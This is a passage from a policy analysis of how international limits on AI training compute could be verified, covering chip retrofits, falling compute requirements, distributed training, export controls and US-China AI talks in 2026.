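Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware still to be designed and manufactured. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, so he would add on-site cameras or guards and continuously check who enters and which machines they touch. Standards already exist for rooms that prevent secret information from leaking out, but the equipment is expensive, and workers assemble and test much of it by hand, so it would be hard to install quickly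 across whole data centers. Cankaya suggests settling for enclosures that limit hidden communication to a very low rate, which may be enough because large amounts of AI work produce a lot of data.

Maintenance would complicate verification. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators of a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have to replace about 450 a year, more than one a day. Inspectors would have to witness each replacement or check the new seal afterwards, so a large data center would probably need them permanently on site.

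### How much is lost when chips ship without features

Retrofits considerably weaken the claim that governments lose their chance once chips ship without verification features. A tap can be just as useful on a five-year-old cluster as on a new one. The US hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI compute, largely in the kind of big data centers that retrofits are meant for. If the retrofits worked, governments could monitor much of the compute already installed without waiting for Nvidia's next architecture or for owners to replace their chips.

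Retrofits shorten the production time $P$ in the timing condition, because most of the parts for taps and meters are already on sale. Installation time $I$ would depend on the number of sites rather than on how quickly new chips replace old ones. Fitting a guarantee processor beside existing chips would be slower, taking two to three years by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. Both approaches still require research time $R$. The designs for taps and audit rooms have not yet had a full hardware demonstration, and the power-meter results are weak without help from other methods that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to fund prototypes now and have outside experts try to break them, but a much weaker reason to rush a new feature into the next generation of chips.

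On-chip features still have some advantages over retrofits. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, which would matter most for an agreement with a low compute threshold. Retrofits also require access to the building and close control of everything that enters or leaves it, so a government could make them useless by refusing access.

None of these devices helps with chips that inspectors can't find, which makes sales and resale records more urgent than the devices themselves.

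## Falling compute requirements and distributed training

The number of hidden chips that inspectors can tolerate depends on how many chips a forbidden project needs. The number needed falls every year as developers find better training methods, and it would keep falling even if TSMC and Nvidia kept their positions. As it falls, more companies and states can reach a given capability, and they can do it at smaller sites. Newer training methods also work over slow connections, so a developer can split training among several sites.

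### The frontier and a fixed capability

By contrast, the compute used for the most advanced systems is growing, and has historically doubled every six months. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030.

If a capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, it would take 10,000 after about two years. Over the same period, a frontier training run would grow from 100,000 to about 1.8 million. Frontier developers also benefit from the better methods, so they stay ahead.

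A regulator concerned only with the most advanced system at any moment could therefore keep watching a few enormous clusters. This approach is less useful for a treaty that caps training, because the cap stops the frontier from moving but the compute needed to reach it keeps falling unless research stops too.

### Why the estimates differ

The standard historical estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of error fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues used a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on, and measured how much less of both a developer needed each year for the same error. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature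 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, also cites a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another research group's estimate of threefold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, $C$, and related it to the operations used in training, $F$:

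$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The variable $k$ measures the benefit of extra compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With the average values $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, it falls about sixfold a year.

The range around this figure runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Separating $k$ from $b$ requires models of different sizes trained in the same way, and enough data was available for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. One family implies a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold fall. Because $k$ appears in an exponent, a modest difference in its estimated value greatly changes the result.

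MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, the analysis includes only models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. The median result is a 16-fold reduction per year. A weighted average gives about 60-fold, but the weights are subjective. The post forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

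In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader argued that these figures are too high. Newer models may score well because developers tuned them to the tests or because test questions leaked into the training data. Many also reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. This last point matters less for verification than for measuring algorithmic progress, since a violator could make the same substitution.

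Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change such estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would leave much of the decline in compute requirements unaffected.

### How long until 10,000 chips are enough

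If the requirement falls by a factor of $a$ each year, the time it takes to drop from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(Q_0/Q_1)}{\ln a}.$$

The table starts from a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today.

| Yearly fall | Years until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 | Until 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
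| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The right-hand columns are less certain than the first because they assume that a rate holds over a thousandfold range. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress is equally fast at every scale. The rates also come from years of heavy investment in AI research, and an agreement might well reduce that investment. Cost falls somewhat faster than the chip count. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing every year, so a threefold annual fall in the compute required means a nearly fourfold annual fall in cost.

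Hidden stocks are growing at the same time. Suppose a violator can gather 10,000 unregistered H100-equivalents today and that this number grows 2.5-fold a year with the world's stock. The violator would have enough compute for the capability in the table after 1.1 years at the threefold rate and after 0.6 years at the 16-fold rate. If a registry froze the hidden stock at 10,000, the times would be the 2.1 and 0.8 years in the table. Registering every new chip would delay the violator by almost a year if progress is slow, but by less than three months if it is fast.

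Which rate applies probably depends on whether anyone has already built the system that the agreement is meant to prevent. If nobody has, a violator has to work out how to build it alone, and the lower estimates seem to fit better. Once the system exists, others can copy published methods and learn from its answers, so MIRI's figures become more relevant. This is another reason for the timing condition to include $D$, the date when the capability arrives.

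### Distillation and computing at the time of use

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. Ansari describes a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos found in rules based on a compute threshold. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student trained with less compute than the threshold. He also cites their estimate that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining.

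A treaty could close the first loophole by counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total. That works only if inspectors know which teacher the developer used. Models already on the market can serve as teachers, and inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether someone is collecting their answers.

Developers have also moved some of their effort from pretraining to inference. In a January 2025 working draft, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo cited press reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and others disputed that scaling had hit any limit. Reasoning models offered another way to improve results. Caputo concluded that thresholds based on training compute would miss part of the improvement and that regulators would have to track more companies.

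This weakens the threshold more than it does chip counting. A model that runs for an hour on each problem occupies chips for that hour, so a violator with few chips can run only a few copies at once. But a few copies may be enough for some dangerous uses, such as helping design a weapon.

### Training over slow connections

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they average their corrections, which requires extremely fast links. Low-communication training lets each group work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it as follows:

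1. Each participant starts from the same model and trains it for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The participant calculates how much each of the model's weights has changed. From every block of 4,096 changes it keeps the 64 largest and rounds each to 2 bits. It saves the remainder and carries most of it into the next round.
3. Everyone uploads these changes, downloads the others', averages them and applies the result.

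Sending a whole block of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits. Sending only the 64 selected changes takes 896 bits, or 146 times less, because each change needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The exchange also happens every 30 steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. Over connections with download speeds of 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of 110, each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

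When Kryś and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, the largest models pretrained over the internet had about 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026 as the largest such run, has 72 billion. The last column below uses a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations |
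|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200s | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That is slightly higher than the score of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023, which trained on nearly twice as much text. A large model can still score poorly. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another project trained over the internet, scored 24.2% at the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested, about what guessing would achieve.

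Pluralis-8B is much smaller than the Covenant model but was trained on ordinary hardware. Each Covenant participant needed enough memory for the entire model, whereas Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cut the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. They compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, which achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralized system of H100s.

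### What distributed runs still need

These methods reduce traffic between chips but not the number of operations. By the approximation in the table, Covenant-72B used about half of the $10^{24}$ operations that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, so a run slightly more than twice as large would exceed the strictest limit. A run would have to be about 2,100 times as large to reach $10^{27}$ operations.

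The Pluralis figures imply a pool with roughly the peak speed of 40 H100s. Matching 100,000 H100s would probably take hundreds of thousands of consumer machines. That is conceivable, since the volunteer science project Folding@home had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. But Folding@home ran very different calculations, and an organizer who must recruit the public can hardly keep the project secret.

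Both 2026 runs also relied on central services that a government could shut down. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage, and a single program admitted machines to the Pluralis run. Some developers want to remove such control points, but Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized system in 2025.

A state with its own sites and private cables is a more serious concern for a treaty. AI companies already train models across several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. A state could divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 sites of 1,000, each drawing a little over a megawatt. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes and that an operator could vary the interval to hide the pattern.

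Splitting a project across many sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more sites to find. If each site independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one of 100 would be over 99%. If the capability needed only 10,000 H100-equivalents, the state could use ten such sites, and the chance would drop to 40%. Distributed training is therefore most dangerous when compute requirements are also falling. The 5% is only illustrative, and the actual chance depends on how small a facility outsiders can detect.

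### Is compute a usable proxy for risk?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects hard-coded thresholds to fail. If the strongest version of her view is right, the window never existed, because compute was never the right thing for inspectors to measure.

In Ho and colleagues' data, compute predicts capability fairly well at any one time but badly over several years. Ten times more compute raises a model's score by about 0.39 units on their scale. With training compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, matching that gain in 1.3 years. GPT-5 scored 1.05 units above GPT-4. At 0.3 units a year, models trained under a fixed compute threshold could make another improvement of that size in about three and a half years. Across the full range of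 estimates, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, it would take between two and ten years.

A threshold therefore becomes outdated, but it isn't meaningless before then. Governments could lower it on a schedule, though they would have to monitor more people each time. Hooker's objection to the initial threshold is harder to answer. Capability is not the same as risk, and nobody knows how much compute the first catastrophically dangerous system will take. A government that wants to be safe has to set the limit low, where verification is hardest.

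### Is AI compute just distributed computing?

Mueller objects more broadly that AI compute is just distributed computing and can't be governed separately from the rest. Ansari calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature and accepts that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade.

The training runs over the internet support Mueller's description for small models, since no realistic inspectorate could police every group of machines equivalent to 40 H100s. They don't yet support it for frontier training, which still takes specialized chips in quantities that few organizations own. His description may become accurate for any given capability as the compute it requires falls, so the evidence suggests that the window for verification is closing, not that it never existed. If the requirement falls between threefold and 16-fold a year, a capability that now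 takes 100,000 H100-equivalents would take only 100 in 2.5 to 6.3 years.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, accepts much of the technical premise but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers assume that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

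In their scheme, hardware in each data center produces, for every job, a short code that fixes which program, data and model the job used, much as a network tap's hashes fix the traffic. A neutral data center that both sides built and guard does the checking, instead of an audit room at the operator's site. The operator sends it the underlying data encrypted. The tests can also be secret, and the neutral data center releases only the verdict.

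The codes could come from the confidential-computing features of existing chips or from devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think states might design and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months, whereas new on-chip features would take several years. Using both would prevent a flaw in one from compromising the whole system.

Much of this has not been built yet. Harack and colleagues call for research on whether confidential computing can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks, and on how much the network devices would cost and how long they would take to install. Nobody has a detailed plan for a neutral data center that rival states would trust with their secrets. Militaries may want to keep data centers at undisclosed locations, perhaps in movable containers, and nobody has worked out how to monitor those. The positive verdict is an expert judgment rather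 than a test result, and its contributors include Scher and Aarne, whose work underlies several of the other timelines.

The larger gap is undeclared sites. The scheme checks computation in data centers that inspectors can enter, including small ones, and relies largely on intelligence agencies and satellites to find others. Harack and colleagues also warn that the best consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover them, limit what they can do or accept the risk.

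Suppose a capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents when the five years of work begin. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the slowest rate in the table, the capability would need about 410 when the work ends. At sixfold it would need 13. At 16-fold the formula gives less than one chip, which mostly shows that such a rate can't last that long. Even at the threefold rate, inspectors who could perfectly verify every declared data center would still have to look for a violator with a few hundred chips.

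## Supply-chain leverage and verification by consent

Most methods for checking declared compute work only if a government lets a rival's inspectors, or their devices, into its data centers. In consent-based verification, rival states agree to check each other, usually in return for the same access. Supply-chain leverage is a different arrangement, in which states that control a step of chip production make verification features or reporting a condition of sale. Proponents of the closing-window argument often merge the two, writing as if concentrated chipmaking would lead governments to grant this access.

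*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require. National technical means, such as satellites, need little or no access to the suspected country. Access-dependent methods, such as inspections, need that country's approval. Hardware-dependent methods need rules about advanced chips. Supply-chain leverage can secure the chip rules, but only the suspected government can approve an inspection.

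| | Supply-chain leverage | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Every supplier at one step of production | Both rivals, plus any state that hosts their fabs |
| What the verifying side can learn | Who bought the chips, and whatever the chips report | What happens at declared sites, whoever made the chips |
| What the monitored side must trust | Hardware that its opponent designed | The inspectors' conduct and jointly tested devices |
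| Effect of a second supplier | Buyers can refuse the conditions | More sites to inspect, and perhaps another government to persuade |

### Selling chips on conditions

Chips are made in sequential steps, so a state that fully controls one step can set conditions for every chip that passes through it. It can use this leverage to control where chips go or to change their design, the two approaches that the UN Scientific Advisory Board distinguishes. But suppliers at the same step can substitute for one another, so all of them have to apply the conditions. A condition on Nvidia's chips achieves little if the buyer can get something nearly as good from a company that sets no conditions.

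The main attraction of supply-chain leverage is that it can put a feature in a chip without a treaty or any other agreement from the buyer's government. If the pending Chip Security Act became law, foreign customers could buy US chips with location checks or do without US chips.

A seller can learn only about the chips it sold, and current export controls don't provide even that information. Ansari points out that the controls assume someone can confirm how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting the same computing power. The controls don't provide a way to do any of this. Features built into the chips could fill part of the gap, and a seller could also demand visits to the sites where its chips run. Many commercial customers might accept these terms. But the seller would still have no access to a military site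 that runs domestic chips, and no way to notice chips the buyer didn't declare.

After delivery, a seller's main threat is to withhold future chips, which matters only if the buyer wants more. A complete ban removes this leverage because there are no sales to attach conditions to. The United States is fairly close to that position with China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under license in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

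China has some leverage too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Pressure like this can get a government to negotiate, but it can't show whether that government then keeps its promises.

US chip rules also help only one side, because they could give Washington information about foreign data centers but would give Beijing none about American ones, which hold most of the world's AI compute. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centers abroad. If he follows through, even more compute will be in the United States, where a rival can inspect it only with American consent.

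### Tampering, backdoors and remote shutdown

The seller of a chip with verification features worries that the buyer will open it, extract its secret key and forge its reports, so the seller wants a sealed enclosure and updates that the buyer can't block. The buyer worries about a backdoor (a hidden way around the chip's security) and about losing the use of the chip in a crisis, so the buyer wants to open the chip, examine it and refuse updates.

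These demands conflict. An off-switch that stops a forbidden training run could also shut down the buyer's hospitals or army during a trade dispute. Updates repair security flaws, but they also let whoever signs them change the rules after the sale. An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it will do so even if the buyer is only looking for a backdoor.

Better design can remove part of the conflict. A chip that only signs reports gives the seller much less power than one with an off-switch. The buyer could also compare randomly chosen chips from each delivery with a published design, but this might not find every backdoor. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged. Such a change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope.

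Under a consent-based agreement, the two sides can develop the devices together. In 1988, US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit with helping arms control talks progress. States can also avoid shared devices for the most sensitive work. Cankaya argues that his retrofit doesn't require mutually trusted chips, because each side relies on processors it trusts and checks the other's results.

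A commenter on Cankaya's proposal said that the two sides would still need chip tracking that both trusted, because otherwise a government working with its own companies could build data centers without the other side knowing. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem and thought its solutions were more political than technical.

Some governments will object to any foreign device near their secrets, however well it performs in tests. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons to face severe political difficulties. Rules for data centers are easier to agree on, partly because data centers stay in one place.

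### Verified use in place of export bans

A seller could obtain some consent to verification by offering chips in return. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) argue that built-in verification would make broad exports of AI chips feasible. They compare today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers had no reliable way to know how far a car had traveled. Like an odometer, FlexHEG's sealed guarantee processor would give owners a way to prove a chip's location or past use.

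They would also export AI models that run only on such chips, so a buyer couldn't strip out a model's safeguards by moving it to other hardware. This is less useful against a buyer who has a good open model, because that model can run on any suitable chip.

Ammann and Dalrymple's idea suggests an exchange, though they don't call for repealing any particular export ban. A country that can't buy the best chips today could have them if it accepted verification of how it used them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on that treaty, according to Ansari.

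The exchange is attractive for countries that have no prospect of making advanced chips. China would be harder to persuade, partly because of timing. Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that companies would develop the hardware unprompted, so they propose a three-year program costing about $30 million. It would produce a mature prototype, which chipmakers would then have to turn into a product. If the program began in early 2027, the prototype would be ready in early 2030. By then, Huawei could be producing far more computing power than it does now, and China would probably want American chips less.

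Verified exports also restrict only the buyer. To make them part of an agreement between equals, the United States would have to put the same hardware in its own data centers and let China check the reports.

### Two states that make their own chips

Suppose that State A makes 23 million H100-equivalents a year and State B makes 880,000, roughly what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia and Huawei in 2026. Each has its own fabs and neither buys from the other, so neither has any leverage. They could still verify an agreement to limit training:

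1. Each state declares its fabs, memory factories, packaging plants and data centers.
2. The other state's inspectors record the serial number of every finished chip and watch workers destroy the defective ones.
3. Every chip goes to a declared data center, where inspectors match it to the record.
4. Inspectors check how the data center uses its chips, for instance with network taps and reruns of sampled work.
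5. Each state uses satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers to look for sites that the other did not declare.

Inspectors need to see the defective chips because a fab could hide working ones among them. If 45% of a fab's chips work and it reports 44%, about 2% of its working chips go unrecorded. Memory provides a second check, since a hidden AI chip needs hidden memory too.

Suppose, for illustration, that each state could still divert 1% of its output without detection after all these checks. State A could hide 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than twice the 100,000 that could reach a limit of $10^{27}$ operations in 117 days. State B could hide 8,800 a year and would need over 11 years to collect 100,000. But a limit of $10^{25}$ operations takes only 1,000 to reach, which State B could collect in about six weeks. The larger producer therefore has to accept a more precise count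 if both states are to get the same assurance.

Concentrating chip production in a few fabs makes verification cheaper, but verification doesn't logically require it. If inspectors counted equally well at every fab, neither state could hide more chips by dividing the same output among twice as many fabs. More fabs would mainly mean more work for inspectors. Keeping two inspectors at a fab around the clock takes about ten people, so ten fabs would need 100 and fifty would need 500. That is expensive, but two large states could easily afford it.

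This is a better reason to think the window is wide than any forecast of how long TSMC will stay ahead. In the timing condition, $C$, the time until concentration lapses, matters for tools that states impose through leverage, but much less for tools that both sides accept. For those, the condition is closer to

$$R + P + I < D,$$

where $D$ is still the time until the dangerous capability arrives. Losing concentration can lengthen installation time $I$ by adding sites, but it doesn't end the possibility of verification.

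The number of producing states probably matters more than the number of fabs. Two states need one agreement between them, while five would need ten bilateral agreements or a shared inspectorate, and any state could refuse to join. A secret fab also becomes easier to build as chipmaking skills spread.

In practice, verification would already involve more than two states, because the American side depends on TSMC plants in Taiwan and memory factories in South Korea. Both governments would have to admit inspectors acceptable to Beijing. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Beijing and Taipei could not easily accept each other's officials. Inspectors from a neutral body might be the only workable choice.

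Rivals with separate industries have managed comparable problems before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only after substantial preparation. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, assuming inspectors had access. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. None of this requires a chip monopoly, but the preparation needed is a reason to start well before an agreement.

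### Would a state with its own chips agree?

Defenders of the closing-window argument can reply that the two-state case assumes the hardest part, since a state that makes its own chips has less reason to let inspectors in. Let $v$ be what a state gains from its rival's restraint, $m$ what it gains from chips or other benefits that it can get only by joining, and $c$ the cost of limiting its own AI work and exposing its secrets. It has reason to join if

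$$v + m > c.$$

A domestic chip industry reduces $m$, possibly to zero. It may also raise $c$, because a state with plenty of chips gives up more when it accepts a limit. If China's only reason to join were access to Nvidia's chips, the reply would be right, and the chance of an agreement would shrink as Huawei's output grew.

But having its own chip industry doesn't make a state any safer from its rival's AI, so $v$ remains. An agreement also becomes more valuable to the United States as China gains the ability to build dangerous systems without American hardware. Washington has little need for a treaty to hold China back as long as it hopes to do so by denying China chips.

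Nuclear diplomacy offers a little evidence that weaker states don't agree to limits more readily. After Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November 2026, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) carried the argument that China's nuclear arsenal was still far too small for three-way negotiations to be fair or realistic. If Beijing thinks the same way about AI, it may become more willing to accept mutual limits as it catches up. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections without having a shared missile supplier.

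The reply is therefore a strong objection to verified exports but a weaker one to mutual inspection. Agreement may be hardest to reach while one side is catching up, because that side has reason to delay until it can negotiate as an equal. Someone could develop a dangerous AI system during that delay.

### US-China talks since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments' only previous round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement at first, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By late September the two sides had held a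 first session, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

Both governments announced the dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington that month. Their statements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

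Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

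None of these announcements commits either country to allowing inspections, listing its data centers or limiting training. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

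Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into claims that each side could check, and how to develop the tools in a way both could trust. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both sides accept will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities. Barnett suggested an exchange of data-center locations as an early diplomatic step. This would give each government something specific to check, but neither has announced such an exchange.

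## Whether export controls and mandated chip features speed up rival chip industries

Using supply-chain leverage may make it end sooner. A country that can't buy foreign chips, or doesn't trust them, has a reason to make its own, and foreign governments can't attach conditions to those. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that cutting China off from AI chips strengthened its incentive to build a supply chain free of US technology. They thought building one would be extremely hard but could eventually weaken compute governance as a whole. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a more specific drawback: if China makes its own chips, the United States can't get future on-chip features into them.

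This is awkward for the closing-window argument because Barnett recommends export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated. If controls speed up a rival industry, they shorten $C$, the time until that concentration ends.

### From a blocked import to a domestic chip

The feedback would work in stages:

1. A ban takes foreign chips off the market, or distrust makes buyers avoid them.
2. Buyers turn to domestic chips that they would otherwise have rejected as too slow, so domestic makers sell more and can charge more.
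3. Those companies and their government invest in fabs, equipment and software.
4. Engineers learn from producing at scale, and a larger fraction of the chips work.
5. Domestic chips become good and plentiful enough that buyers stay with them even if imports resume.

Learning to reduce defects can raise chip output as much as building new fabs. By the yield formula used earlier, 26% of 665 mm² dies work at a fab with 0.2 defects per square centimeter. If its engineers halve the defects, 51% work, and output nearly doubles without any new machines.

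A ban on chip sales helps a rival's chipmakers by increasing demand for their chips. But controls on chipmaking equipment and memory hold them back, because extra demand can't quickly make up for missing EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory.

Controls on chipmaking equipment can set off the same feedback one step up the supply chain, by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025, though its overall chip investment dipped slightly. The equipment figure doesn't show how much of the money went to Chinese tools.

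Export controls also need support from abroad. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that the United States can't slow China much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking tools. The proposed Match Act would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older lithography equipment that Chinese fabs rely on. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington acted alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, suffered violations and mistrust even under favorable conditions. Washington also set off political crises when it extended its own controls to its allies' companies.

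### Yoon and colleagues on strictness and evasion

Ansari summarizes a game-theoretic model of this trade-off by Yoon and colleagues (2026). In the model, controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while controls that are too lax let the rival keep getting around them. The most effective controls lie in between, with carefully calibrated enforcement and compliance costs that the regulated companies can manage.

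The result depends on treating the rival as a strategic player that can respond by evading the controls or by innovating. It also requires that stricter controls make innovation more worthwhile. If the rival were already investing as much as it usefully could, stricter controls would not lead it to invest more, so they would not backfire in this way.

The model can show that a control might be too strict, but determining whether the actual US controls are too strict would require measuring how much Chinese investment responds to them. The model also puts strictness on a single scale, so it doesn't distinguish between banning chips and banning the machines that make them.

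The best level of strictness depends on what the controls are for, too. Let $L$ be the compute a rival imports legally, $E$ what it obtains by evasion and $D_h$ what it makes at home. A government that wants to hold back the rival's AI development would try to minimize

$$L + E + D_h.$$

A government that cares mainly about verification through leverage would worry more about $E + D_h$, because it can attach conditions to $L$. It would accept more legal sales than the first government if those sales displaced smuggling or domestic production. This simplified comparison isn't from Yoon and colleagues, but it shows why a successful export control can still be bad for verification.

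### Chinese production in late 2026

Since Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, the news has been mostly about plans and demand. In September, Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to the business site Inc. Russia. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the company plans further generations for 2028 and 2029. These launch dates give little indication of how many chips Huawei will produce.

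Demand in China for domestic chips is strong. Hart (2026) reports in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, published on a little-known AI news site, that Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, almost 2,000% more than a year earlier. Hart also cites a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of the year. Huawei says it outsells Nvidia in China, but the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức notes in *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* that the company gave no sales figures.

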